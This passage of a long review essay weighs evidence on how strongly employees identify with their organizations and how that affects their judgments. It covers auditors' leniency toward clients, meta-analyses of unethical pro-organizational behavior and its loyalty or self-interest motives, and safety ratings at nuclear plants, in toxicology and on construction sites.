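Alex's lies hurt a client and a rival firm, but strong identifiers seemed to judge their organization less harshly even when it mistreated a coworker. Topa, Moriano and Morales (2013), in *Organizational injustice*, asked 334 Spanish employees to think of a coworker whom their organization had treated badly. Strong identifiers were somewhat more likely to blame an honest misunderstanding or circumstances beyond the organization's control (β = .17), and they saw less injustice (β = −.35).

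The second figure is large but hard to interpret. Most of the injustice questionnaire was about how bosses treat employees in general, and employees probably identify more with employers that treat people fairly. Each respondent also had a different incident in mind. Topa and colleagues added the direct path from identification to injustice only after their original model fit the data poorly. Their survey gives some reason to doubt that sharing an employer with the victim cancels the tendency to excuse the employer, but it can't show how large that tendency is.

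### People whose job is to judge

Auditors are a harder test, because they have professional training and an explicit duty to be objective. An external auditor works for an accounting firm and examines the accounts of the firm's clients. She needs to know a client well to audit it properly, and over time she may come to identify with it. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practicing auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to go along with the accounting treatment it preferred. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more strongly with their profession, were less likely to do so. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found the same link between identifying with a client and going along with it among 141 Swedish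 auditors outside the four largest firms. Those who identified more with a client also admitted to more acts that lower audit quality.

Unlike a client's own employees, an auditor doesn't belong to the client, can lose it to another firm without losing her job, and has a duty to doubt it. These differences should make identification weaker and its effects smaller, yet the link still appears, which suggests that expertise and a formal duty of objectivity don't fully protect a person's judgment. But auditors have a motive that the discrimination study's respondents lacked, since the client pays their firm. An auditor's decision may also differ from her opinion, because she may accept a treatment that she privately thinks is second best. We therefore can't tell from these surveys how far an ordinary employee's opinion of her employer would shift.

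The auditor studies also support the distinction between identification and commitment. *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting* (Herda and Lavelle) measured both among auditors and found that they had opposite effects on objectivity. A researcher who used commitment as a proxy for identification could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

#### Professional identity as a counterweight

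Auditors who see themselves as members of a profession have another self-image to protect, and they do so by being rigorous. Bauer (2015) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*. Auditors who identified more strongly with a client, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. When Bauer reminded them of their professional identity, stronger identification no longer led to more agreement, and the auditors became more skeptical. They had no history with the client, so familiarity from years of working together can't explain the leniency.

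Internal auditors examine the organization that employs them. In another experiment, Burt had 83 internal auditors rate the severity of four weaknesses in financial controls. Some imagined that the weaknesses were at their own organization, and others imagined that they were at a company it had recently acquired. Beforehand, about half had read the code of ethics of their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, and confirmed that they followed it or a similar one. The others had read an unrelated news article. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from the overall mean on a seven-point scale. Positive numbers mean harsher ratings.

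| What they read first | Own employer | Newly acquired company |
|---|---|---|
| News article | −0.27 | 0.03 |
| Code of ethics | 0.33 | −0.08 |

Auditors who had not read the code were 0.3 points more lenient toward their own employer, a small gap that missed the significance threshold Burt had set for the comparison. Those who had read it rated their own employer's weaknesses 0.6 points more severely than those who had read the news article, and more severely than a comparison group of 34 external auditors did. The code made almost no difference to ratings of the acquired company, so it didn't make auditors harsher in general. It seems to have mattered where their loyalties were most involved. They may have overcorrected, perhaps because reading a page about objectivity and then being asked about their own employer hinted fairly strongly at what was expected of them.

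The comparison was a weak test of identification itself. Auditors assigned to their own employer scored 4.64 out of 7 on a measure of overlap between themselves and the organization, and those assigned to the acquired company scored 4.31. With so small a difference, Burt could easily have missed a real bias. Other evidence on internal auditors is also inconclusive. Burt reports that Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell (2012), in *The effects of employer and client identification*, found internal auditors no more lenient than external ones, whereas Bedard and Graham, working from records of actual audits, found internal auditors usually more lenient. Burt and Libby (2021), in *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments*, the published version of the experiment, accordingly describe earlier findings on organizational identity as mixed.

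However, in a Swedish-language report on their survey, Öhman and Svanberg (2015) concluded that identifying with the profession's core values did not seem to offset the effect of identifying with a client. Perhaps a professional identity helps only when people are reminded of it. Bauer and Burt both reminded participants of it just before the judgment, while the Swedish survey measured how strongly auditors identified with the profession in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bamber and Iyer also measured general identification and found that auditors who identified more with the profession resisted clients more. The experiments give better evidence about cause than the surveys do, and they suggest that a reminder helps. They don't show how long its effect lasts, or whether it would work in occupations without a code and a professional body to enforce it.

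### Speech, judgment and private belief

There is reasonable evidence that strongly identified employees speak more defensively about their employer to outsiders, but the link is small and only a correlation. Ploeger and Bisel's result makes intuitive sense and would probably hold up in other samples. Showing that identification caused the defensiveness would take an experiment that raised identification before the cousin asked the question.

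The evidence is stronger for moral judgment. Ma's laboratory study assigned identification at random and found a moderate effect, the employee survey found a result in the same direction, and Bauer found a similar tendency among professionals. None of these studies had real employees judge a proven offense by their own employer under controlled conditions. Still, it is quite likely that identification makes people somewhat more lenient toward wrongdoing that helps the organization, even though they continue to regard it as wrong. Several meta-analyses address the separate question of whether they would also commit such acts themselves.

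The evidence that identification changes what employees privately believe happened is weak. The closest experiment is still the one on Catholics and the accused priest, and Ma's survey suggests otherwise, since strong identifiers reported as much misconduct as anyone else. A fairly simple addition to Ploeger and Bisel's design could help test this. Using a real case, researchers could ask each respondent, after replying to the cousin, to estimate anonymously the probability that the company had discriminated, and pay more for estimates that matched the eventual ruling. If strong identifiers defended the company to the cousin but gave the same probabilities as everyone else, identification would have changed only what they said.

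## Do strongly identified employees break rules for the employer, and is loyalty the reason?

An employee who judges her manager's lie leniently might still refuse to tell one herself. Researchers who study unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) examine whether employees would break a law or an ethical norm to benefit the company. Those who identify strongly with their employer report slightly more willingness to do so than their colleagues. It is less clear that loyalty is the reason, because traits linked to self-interest predict UPB considerably better than attachment to the employer does.

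Unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) can be an act, such as falsifying a report to get a product to market, or an omission, such as keeping critical information from a customer to make a sale. The usual definition covers only voluntary conduct, not conduct that a supervisor ordered or a job description requires. *Investigating When and Why Psychological Entitlement Predicts Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (Lee et al., 2019) gives the example of the engineering firm Siemens, which had to pay €2.5 billion in fines because employees had used bribes to win large contracts. An Italian manager explained that refusing would have cost Siemens the business and "a foot in the door in the Italian market". The manager mentioned only the company's interests, but winning a large contract can also help a manager's career.

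Most researchers measure UPB with six statements from Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*. These include misrepresenting the truth to make the organization look good and exaggerating the truth about its products to customers. Respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether they would do these things if it helped the organization. Most people disagree. When Payne (2023), in *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, surveyed 281 American civil engineers, their average score was 1.80. An engineer who answered "disagree" (2) to every statement would therefore have scored as more willing than average. High scorers in this research are often people who disagree less strongly, and seldom people who are eager to do these things.

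### Does identification have an effect by itself?

Umphress and colleagues expected identification to lead to unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB), especially among people with positive reciprocity beliefs, who think that good treatment should be repaid. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly were more willing to engage in UPB only if they also held strong reciprocity beliefs. The researchers concluded that "strong organizational identification alone does not predict unethical behavior". This result surprised them, according to BYU Marriott School of Management's *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love*. Some later articles, including Payne's in its introduction, cite the study as if it had found a direct effect.

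Suppose two saleswomen both score 4.5 out of 5 on identification, and their company has paid for both to take evening degrees. One thinks she owes the company for that, while the other thinks the company was simply investing in its staff. The results suggest that the first is more likely to hide a product's faults from a customer. She might do so out of gratitude, which is how John Bingham, one of the researchers, described reciprocity to the university's press office. But she might also do so out of self-interest, because someone who believes that favors should be returned may expect the company to return hers. The article itself raised this possibility, suggesting that these employees may anticipate a future reward.

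Chen, Chen and Sheldon (2016), in *Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win*, did find that identification predicted UPB on its own, without reciprocity beliefs. They ran three studies in China and the United States. In the first, employees who identified more strongly engaged in more UPB. Moral disengagement, the excuse-making that Bandura described, mediated the relationship, meaning that identification predicted disengagement, which in turn predicted UPB. The second study found the same pattern, which was stronger among employees who saw more competition in their industry. Chen and colleagues reason that excuses for helping the company dishonestly become more compelling when its survival is at stake.

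In a survey, however, researchers have to assume the order of the links in such a chain. A salesman may mislead customers first and think up the excuses afterwards. Chen and colleagues sought stronger evidence of cause in their third study, an experiment in which participants responded to a written scenario. The results again supported the chain, so it is quite plausible that identification can make people more willing to break rules for an employer, at least in an imagined situation.

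Payne tested the same chain on the engineers and found that identification was unrelated to both moral disengagement (r = −.10) and UPB (r = −.04), though disengagement and UPB were strongly related (r = .59). With 281 people, the true correlation between identification and UPB among such engineers probably lies between −.16 and .08. Identifying with the profession made no difference either (r = .00), which fits the suggestion from the auditing studies that professional identity helps mainly when something reminds people of it.

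### How large is the link?

Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples totaling 8,861 participants. They estimated the average correlation between identification and UPB at .188 (95 percent confidence interval .125 to .251). They searched a dissertation database as well as the usual scholarly ones, which should reduce the bias toward studies that found an effect. They also corrected the estimate for unreliable questionnaires, so the correlations in ordinary surveys will tend to be lower. With scales as reliable as Payne's, for example, a true correlation of .188 would appear as about .15.

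A correlation of .188 means that identification and UPB share about 3.5 percent of their variance. If both scores follow a bell curve, 56 of every 100 employees with above-median identification are also above the median for UPB, compared with 44 of every 100 with below-median identification. Across the correlation's confidence interval, the first figure ranges from 54 to 58. An investigator who suspected employees because they identified strongly with the company would therefore do little better than chance.

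The difference is relatively larger at the extremes. Among the tenth of employees who identify most strongly, about 17 in 100 would be in the top tenth for UPB, compared with 10 in 100 if the two were unrelated. This may matter in practice, since a few people can do a company and its customers great harm. These figures are rough because UPB scores bunch near the bottom of the scale instead of following a bell curve.

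Other meta-analyses also find a positive link. Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, found one from 67 samples with 20,957 people, and employees who identified more with their supervisor also tended to engage in more UPB. But meta-analyses of the same literature share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

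The correlation also varies a good deal between workplaces. The confidence interval shows how precisely the average across samples is known, and a particular workplace can fall well outside it. Payne's engineers did, and so did the 252 employees of a Chinese textile manufacturer whom Lee and colleagues surveyed, among whom the correlation was .28. National culture may explain some of this variation. Li (2024), in *Organizational identification and unethical pro-organizational behavior*, analyzed 54 studies with 14,836 people and concluded that several cultural dimensions affect the strength of the link. Parkinson, in *Relational Influences on Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, a dissertation that includes another meta-analysis, found a stronger link in collectivist cultures, where people put more weight on their ties to a group. In Mishra, Sharma and Verma (2024), *Unethical Pro-Organizational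 Behavior Across the Cultures*, which covers 16 countries, collectivist societies also appeared more conducive to UPB in general.

Dadaboyev and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link between identification and rule-breaking among men, although the confidence interval for that difference started at zero. Age and length of service had no significant effect on the link, so long service doesn't seem to make identified employees more willing to break rules, even though long-serving employees were more defensive in the discrimination study.

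### Loyalty or self-interest?

For more than a decade, most researchers assumed that employees engaged in unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) mainly for prosocial reasons, to help an employer they identified with and that had treated them well. If that is right, people who are generally self-interested should be less likely to do it. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, Steele, Rees and Berry (2024) used a meta-analysis to compare this account with one in which self-interest is the main motive. They examined how strongly UPB correlated with attitudes, traits and behaviors that have relatively prosocial motives, and with others that have relatively self-interested ones.

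The data supported two of the eight hypotheses derived from the prosocial account and seven of the eight derived from self-interest. In absolute value, UPB's correlations averaged .09 with the prosocial constructs and .33 with the self-interested ones. The table compares these averages with the pooled result for identification and two large correlations from single surveys. The last column again assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

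| Predictor | Source | Correlation with UPB | Shared variance | Of 100 people above the median on it, number in the upper half for UPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial constructs, average | Steele and colleagues | .09 | 1% | 53 |
| Organizational identification | Dadaboyev and colleagues | .19 | 3.5% | 56 |
| Self-interested constructs, average | Steele and colleagues | .33 | 11% | 61 |
| Moral disengagement among engineers | Payne | .59 | 34% | 70 |
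| Psychological entitlement among textile employees | Lee and colleagues | .74 | 55% | 77 |

Among the textile employees, psychological entitlement predicted UPB far better than identification did. Psychological entitlement is a lasting belief that one deserves more than other people, whether or not one has earned it. Someone who agrees with "I honestly feel I'm just more deserving than others" fits poorly with the idea of a selfless employee who lies for the company's sake.

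Averages like these depend on which constructs go into each set, so the choice could favor one side. But a few doubtful choices probably wouldn't produce the .24 gap between the two sets. In a set of eight constructs, replacing one that correlated at .74 with one at .20 would lower the average by only about .07.

A more serious problem is what the constructs measure. UPB is a kind of misconduct, and people who bend rules for themselves are probably more willing to bend them for anyone. A trait that predicts dishonesty in general will therefore predict UPB too, even when the employee has nothing to gain from it. Moral disengagement is a good example. An employee can use it to excuse a lie told purely for the company, as Chen and colleagues propose, and one item on the usual scale is that it is fine to spread rumors to defend people you care about. A high correlation between disengagement and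 UPB is evidence that people make excuses, but it is little evidence of whom they mean to benefit.

Attachment to an employer, however, might have opposing effects. Someone who cares about the company may lie to protect it, or may refuse because a scandal would ruin it. Among Payne's engineers, those who felt more energetic and absorbed in their work were less willing to engage in UPB (r = −.23). In *Exemplifying Procedural Justice While Strengthening Organizational Identification*, Milesi found opposing effects in three studies of leaders whom employees see as representing and championing their group. Employees with such leaders identified more with the organization, which went with stronger intentions to engage in UPB. But fair procedures in the workgroup shifted the direct association between such leaders and UPB in the negative direction. Loyalty could therefore make some people less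 honest and others more careful even if the average correlation is near zero, much as glorification and attachment had opposite relationships with guilt among the Israeli students.

There is also some direct evidence for loyal motives. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A contingency perspective of pro-organizational motives*, measured the motive to help the company among 218 salespeople at a Chinese internet services firm. Those with stronger motives reported more UPB, though the link was weaker among people who saw being moral as an important part of who they were. Measuring the motive directly avoids guessing at it from traits. But respondents may prefer to say they acted for the company, and people who want the company to do well can also want a promotion.

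Chen, Sheldon and colleagues argue in *For the Sake of the Ingroup* that collectivist values discourage employees from misconduct that benefits themselves but encourage misconduct that benefits their group. This is another reason not to treat UPB as ordinary selfishness. If UPB were only a way to get ahead, it would be hard to explain why the same values have opposite effects on the two.

*Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, a meta-analysis by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives the self-interest account some support, but probably less than its correlations imply. Unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) correlated at .226 with organizational citizenship behavior, voluntary help that benefits the organization, and at .232 with workplace deviance, which harms the organization or its members. Bending rules for an employer was thus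 about as closely associated with working against it as with doing extra work for it, which would be odd if these employees were simply loyal. However, the deviance category included deceiving customers, which is often UPB under another name, and moral disengagement, which is an established predictor of UPB. The .232 therefore probably exaggerates how often the same people help and harm their employer.

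Loyalty and self-interest may also be less distinct than the dispute implies. If an employee considers the organization's successes her own, she gains something personally when it succeeds. Lee and colleagues found that entitlement was more strongly linked to UPB among employees who identified more with the company. In their second study, desire for status and moral disengagement together accounted for the link between entitlement and UPB. An entitled employee who wants to be admired may break rules for the company mainly when its success reflects well on him. Much of his reason for cheating would then be self-interest, even though identification affects whom he cheats for.

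Steele and colleagues are probably right that the field underestimated self-interest. Their comparison shows better who engages in UPB than why, though, and they describe the two accounts as compatible. Their revised definition of UPB accordingly allows for both motives. A study could separate these by varying what the employee stands to gain. A salesman who hides a defect in his last week before retirement, with no commission on the sale, gets little out of it. If strong identifiers still hid the defect more often than others did, loyalty would be the better explanation. If the difference appeared only when a promotion was coming up, self-interest would be. (Stock options make the motives still harder to tell apart, since the employee gains whenever the lie raises the share price.)

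### Pressure, teams and tiredness

Some employees may mislead customers because they feel pressured to, rather than out of loyalty or ambition. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moving Beyond Initiative* that researchers have concentrated on voluntary cases, and that some typical unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) is compulsory. An employee whose manager expects her to conceal a fault may do so because she fears the consequences of refusing. The standard questionnaire statements describe what she would do to help the organization, so her answers needn't show whether anyone pressured her.

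The immediate workplace may matter a lot. The 252 employees in the textile survey belonged to 24 teams, and team membership accounted for about 63 percent of the variance in willingness to engage in UPB. Members of the same team gave similar answers, perhaps because they had the same supervisor, sales targets or customs. Luan and colleagues likewise found that employees engage in more UPB when their leaders do. Because most of the variation in the survey was between teams, employees' own identification with the company can't explain much of it unless whole teams also differ in how strongly they identify.

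The largest meta-analysis on the subject, *A Meta-Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro-Organisational Behaviour* (2026), combined 410 studies with 140,808 people and distinguished conditions that attract employees to an organization from those that put them under stress. Both were associated with more UPB. Identification better explained the link between attraction and UPB, while moral disengagement better explained the link between stress and UPB. This only partly fits Chen and colleagues' proposal that identification leads to moral disengagement. The results suggest that many employees start making excuses for unethical behavior because they are under stress, regardless of how they feel about the company.

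Xia, Lu and Wang (2026), in *When good citizens do bad things for their organization*, surveyed 376 employees of Chinese enterprises in two waves and found that those who did more voluntary work for the organization also engaged in more UPB. Ego depletion, the idea that effort uses up a person's capacity for self-control, explained part of the link. If that explanation is right, an employee who has stayed late all week might mislead a customer partly because she is worn out, and loyalty would have contributed only indirectly, by making her stay late.

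### What self-reports can show

Nearly all these findings rely on what people report about themselves. Some versions of the UPB scale ask what respondents would do, and others ask what they have done. As Payne points out, intentions don't always predict behavior. An employee may tell a researcher that she would never exaggerate a product's quality, then do it when a large order depends on it. People who have committed the most serious offenses also have the most reason to hide them, even in an anonymous survey.

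This could distort the link with identification in either direction. The true link would be stronger than .188 if strong identifiers conceal misconduct because admitting it would make the company look bad, and weaker if they admit it more freely because they see less wrong with it. Payne gave the engineers a questionnaire that detects people who describe themselves too favorably, and their scores weren't significantly related to identification or UPB. That is mildly reassuring, but people who describe their character fairly honestly might still lie about a specific offense.

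Pooling more studies doesn't solve this problem. A meta-analysis reduces errors that differ between samples, but any error from the questionnaire itself remains in the average. According to a review that Payne cites, every empirical study of UPB from 2010 to 2020 used the scale by Umphress and colleagues.

Some researchers have therefore begun asking people to make decisions instead of rating statements. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Behavioral Decision-based Measure*, gave some participants a mental load while they chose. Those participants made UPB choices faster but less often. This is what we would expect if people need time to talk themselves into a dishonest act, and it fits the idea that moral disengagement is a form of reasoning. It is harder to reconcile with the finding about tired employees, who presumably also have less capacity to reason.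 A few minutes of distraction may affect people differently than exhaustion after weeks of extra work, or one of the results may be wrong.

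## Do strongly identified employees see fewer hazards and rate the safety culture higher?

An engineer can work beside a hazard for years without knowing how serious it is. She has to estimate the danger, so her feelings about the company can affect her judgment more than they could affect a salesman's knowledge that he has lied to a customer. Employees who feel attached to an organization do tend to rate its safety more favorably, and the link with identification was fairly strong among Danish construction workers. It is much less clear that these favorable ratings are mistaken.

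Most of the evidence concerns either safety culture, which is an organization's shared priorities and practices about safety, or safety climate, which is employees' measured perceptions of those priorities and practices. An international advisory group introduced the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2002 review *Safety Culture*, J.N. Sorensen noted a widespread belief that safety culture matters, but found less evidence for this from nuclear plants than from chemical plants. Researchers usually measure safety culture by asking employees how strongly they agree with favorable statements, such as that safety takes priority over production, and averaging the answers.

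### Nuclear plant workers in Finland

Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993), in *Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*, surveyed 428 employees of a nuclear plant, using questions from earlier surveys of the public and of industrial workers. The plant's employees thought nuclear plants were safer, and a serious accident less likely, than the public did. They also saw no more risk in their work overall than employees of other industrial companies saw in theirs. Plant employees who thought a serious accident was more likely were less committed to the organization.

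Kivimäki and Kalimo's result concerns commitment, so it is only indirect evidence about identification. They describe the correlation as significant, but with 428 people even a correlation of about .10 would be significant.

Kivimäki, Kalimo and Salminen (1995), in *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management*, looked at what else was related to these opinions. Their sample was also 428 nuclear plant workers, apparently the same people, so the two articles amount to one piece of evidence. Perceived risk and commitment were both most closely related to workers' views of top management. Workers who trusted and were satisfied with top managers thought the plant was safer and were more willing to accept the organization's goals and values.

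Trust in management might explain the whole link between commitment and perceived safety. If trust correlates at .5 with commitment and at .4 with perceived safety, then commitment and perceived safety will correlate at .20 (.5 × .4) even if neither affects the other. But identification could also change what an employee believes through trust, so a researcher who holds trust constant might remove part of the effect she is looking for. The workers who trusted their managers may also have had good reason to do so.

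### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, a difference the researchers called an affiliation bias.

The group repeated much of the survey in two other countries. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) reports 150 replies from Canadian toxicologists in 1993, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports 312 from British toxicologists in 1994. About a third of the people they wrote to replied. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each of two statements. The cancer statement was that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals,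 we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. The general statement was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

| Statement and country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer statement, United States | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Cancer statement, Canada | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Cancer statement, Britain | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
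| General statement, Canada | 68.2 | 71.7 | 68.4 |
| General statement, Britain | 51.7 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least willing to accept that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in people. The gaps were much smaller in the later surveys, in Canada and Britain. If we treat the respondents as random samples, the true gap between industry and university toxicologists could be anywhere from about −4 to 36 percentage points in Canada, and from −4 to 23 in Britain. Slovic and colleagues call the affiliation effects among British toxicologists large and statistically significant, which seems too strong for this question. But the American gap was much larger, and all three went in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

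Comparing responses to the two statements is more informative. British industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general more than university toxicologists did, but less when the test had found cancer. In Canada, agreement with the cancer statement was lower than agreement with the general one by 26 points among industry toxicologists, 13 among university toxicologists and 12 among government toxicologists. This looks like the double standard that identity threat would produce.

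The industry toxicologists' doubts also have a reasonable scientific basis. Animal cancer studies often use very high doses, and 85.5 percent of all the British toxicologists surveyed agreed that such studies overestimate human risk because some cancers appear only at those doses. Industry toxicologists had more experience of testing, so they may have given this objection more weight because they understood it better. Asking about studies that found no cancer would help test this explanation. If industry toxicologists found those studies more convincing than university toxicologists did, and studies that found cancer less convincing, expertise would be a poor explanation.

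The ambiguity of the evidence probably matters too. Slovic and colleagues gave toxicologists a summary of four real animal studies of one chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only 8 of the 150 Canadian toxicologists and 8 of the 312 British ones agreed with an official American expert panel on all four. When trained people read the same summary so differently, their other opinions can easily affect their conclusions. In a shorter article with the same title as the American study, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic called affiliation bias "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity".

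#### Does the job change the scientist?

A gap between employers doesn't show that working for one of them changed anybody's mind. People who worry about chemicals may avoid working for companies that make them. Suppose that half of 100 new toxicologists trust animal evidence of cancer. If 10 of those 50 go into industry, along with 25 of the 50 skeptics, then 29 percent of industry's recruits trust that evidence, compared with 62 percent of everyone else. This gap is slightly larger than the American one, and nobody has yet spent a day at work. (Comparisons between AI researchers at companies and at universities have the same problem.)

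The British ratings of 29 hazards give some support to selection, the idea that industry may attract people who worry less about risk of any kind. University toxicologists were more likely than industry ones to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs, nonprescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, by more than 15 percentage points in each case. There were gaps of the same size for suntanning, alcohol and nuclear reactors. Loyalty to an industry could explain the gaps for drugs and workplace chemicals, but most employers of toxicologists have no stake in suntanning.

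Gender can't explain much of the gap between university and industry toxicologists. Women saw more risk than men in 27 of the 29 hazards, and they made up 38 percent of the toxicologists in universities and 23 percent of those in industry. But if women were 20 points more likely than men to call a hazard moderate or high, the difference in their share would produce a gap of only 3 points. Experience is harder to rule out, because university toxicologists did more research and less risk assessment. Slovic and colleagues concluded that affiliation effects exist but that their causes are still hard to separate.

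Researchers could separate the effect of a job from people's choice of job by surveying toxicology students before their first job and again five years later. A gap that grew after they started work would suggest that the job had an effect, though the cause could be loyalty, pay, colleagues or better information.

None of these surveys measured identification. A toxicologist at a pesticide company may feel no attachment to it, and the statements were about chemicals in general, not necessarily her employer's products. Affiliation bias is also only a difference between groups' answers, and the surveys don't establish which group is closer to the truth. University toxicologists may have their own reasons to think that hazards deserve more study.

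### Construction workers who identify with their crew or site

Researchers seldom measure identification and safety ratings in the same people. *Social identity, safety climate and self-reported accidents among construction workers* (Andersen, Nørdam and colleagues, 2018) measured both in 478 workers building two large public hospitals in Denmark. The workers rated how strongly they identified with their workgroup and with the construction site. They also rated the safety climate of each, for example whether foremen encouraged them to follow the safety rules even when the schedule was tight.

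The workers identified more with their workgroup than with the site. The table shows how closely each kind of identification correlated with each safety rating.

| | Workgroup's safety climate | Site's safety climate |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with the workgroup | .56 | .37 |
| Identification with the site | .41 | .52 |

Workers' identification with an organization was much more closely related to how they rated its safety (27 to 31 percent of variance shared) than to their willingness to break rules for their employer (about 3.5 percent).

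A cheerful mood would raise all the ratings at once, so it can't easily explain why each kind of identification correlated most strongly with the safety rating for the same group. The two kinds of identification also correlated with each other (.52), so the difference looks smaller in the raw correlations than it was. If we use the published correlations to calculate the link for each kind with the other held constant, the β for the site's safety climate is .45 for identification with the site and .13 for identification with the workgroup. For the workgroup's safety climate, the β is .17 for identification with the site and .47 for identification with the workgroup.

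There are still several reasons for caution. The workers came from 15 companies and the site was a temporary project, so neither measure quite captured identification with an employer. The questionnaire included items such as "I share the goals and values of the construction site", which many researchers would count as commitment. Andersen and colleagues suggest that identification may improve the safety climate, but a good safety climate could just as plausibly strengthen identification. A foreman who stops work when the scaffolding looks unsafe gives his crew reason both to rate safety highly and to feel that they belong.

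Workers who rated their workgroup's safety climate higher were less likely to report an accident in the previous 14 days, with odds about 41 percent lower for each unit on the climate measure. Ratings of the site's safety climate had a weaker link to reported accidents, and it was not statistically significant. The same data could help test whether identification makes workers' ratings too generous. If it does, strong identifiers should have more accidents than weak identifiers who gave the same rating. Andersen and colleagues don't report this comparison, and it would need an independent record of accidents, since strong identifiers might also report fewer of the accidents they have.

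Identification could also make a workplace safer. *Workers' relational identification with supervisors influences safety behaviour in construction projects* (2022) reports a survey of 120 workers in which those who identified more with their supervisor also reported behaving more safely. If identification causes the safer behaviour, a loyal crew might rate its safety highly because it really is careful. But earlier research described by Andersen and colleagues found that identification within a crew affected how workers responded to safety rules from the site's management, so a close crew might also resist a rule it saw as an outsider's.

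### Managers and front-line staff

Managers usually rate safety more highly than the people who do the hazardous work. Marín, Lipscomb and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Safety Climate Across Construction Personnel*, surveyed 266 workers, 55 supervisors and 32 site managers at 26 Colombian construction companies, and the managers gave the highest ratings. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* reports a survey of senior managers, supervisors and front-line workers at 92 hospitals, in which front-line workers saw more problems than senior managers did.

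Identification may partly explain why managers rate safety culture higher than nurses do, since managers have probably put more of themselves into the organization. *Patient Safety Culture in Latin American Hospitals*, a review, similarly argues that leaders should be expected to give more positive assessments because of their investment in the organization. But other differences between managers and nurses could also explain the gap. A manager knows the written procedures but sees less of how nurses carry them out, especially at night, and staff may hide shortcuts from her. If safety is part of her job, she is also rating her own work. A study would have to measure identification among both managers and nurses to show that it contributes to the gap.

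Marín and colleagues compared the workers', supervisors' and managers' ratings with each company's injury rate over three years. No group's ratings were significantly related to the injury rate, but companies where workers and managers disagreed more had higher rates. One possible reason is that employees at some companies rate everything highly, and subtracting one group's rating from the other's removes this shared tendency. With only 26 companies, though, a correlation had to reach about .39 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real link between ratings and injuries. It also had little more than one manager per company, so one optimistic manager could account for a company's gap.

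The American hospitals where senior managers and front-line staff differed most in their ratings of the safety climate also tended to have the worst ratings overall. This may be partly arithmetic, because if senior managers give good ratings everywhere, a hospital where nurses give poor ones will have both a low average and a large gap.

### Do favorable ratings match a plant's record?

If loyalty determined employees' safety ratings, the ratings would have little to do with how safely a plant runs. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared ratings with performance at American nuclear plants. In the summer of 2010, an industry body invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 sites, covering 97 percent of the operating plants, to take a survey. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48 percent responded, and the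 researchers used 2,876 of the replies. They averaged each site's answers to 60 statements and compared the averages with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

The table gives the correlations for eight of the eleven. A negative number means that plants with better ratings had fewer problems. With 63 plants, a correlation must be slightly above .25 or below -.25 to be significant.

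| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −.37 | −.27 |
| Chemical impurities in the plant's systems | −.27 | −.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −.36 | −.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −.11 | −.31 |
| Inspection findings about how the plant identifies and fixes problems | −.37 | −.27 |
| Safety complaints from staff to the regulator | −.21 | −.36 |
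| Level of regulatory oversight | −.23 | −.30 |
| Rate of accidents that injured workers | .01 | −.25 |

Six of the eleven correlations were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011. Shutdowns, chemical impurities and the inspection findings about fixing problems were related to the ratings in both years. Across all eleven measures, the correlation averaged about −.26 in 2010 and −.27 in 2011, which corresponds to about 7 percent of the variance. Employees' ratings therefore provide some information about safety, but not much. With correlations of this size, about 58 of every 100 plants with above-average ratings would also have a better-than-average safety record, compared with 50 if the ratings were unrelated to safety.

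Shutdowns and impurities are the most convincing of these measures because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Complaints are harder to interpret because they come from the plant's own staff, and a low number could mean that there is little to complain about or that people are afraid to complain. Plants whose employees said they were readier to question things and report problems had fewer complaints to the regulator in both years (−.41 and −.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they lose confidence in the plant's own procedures.

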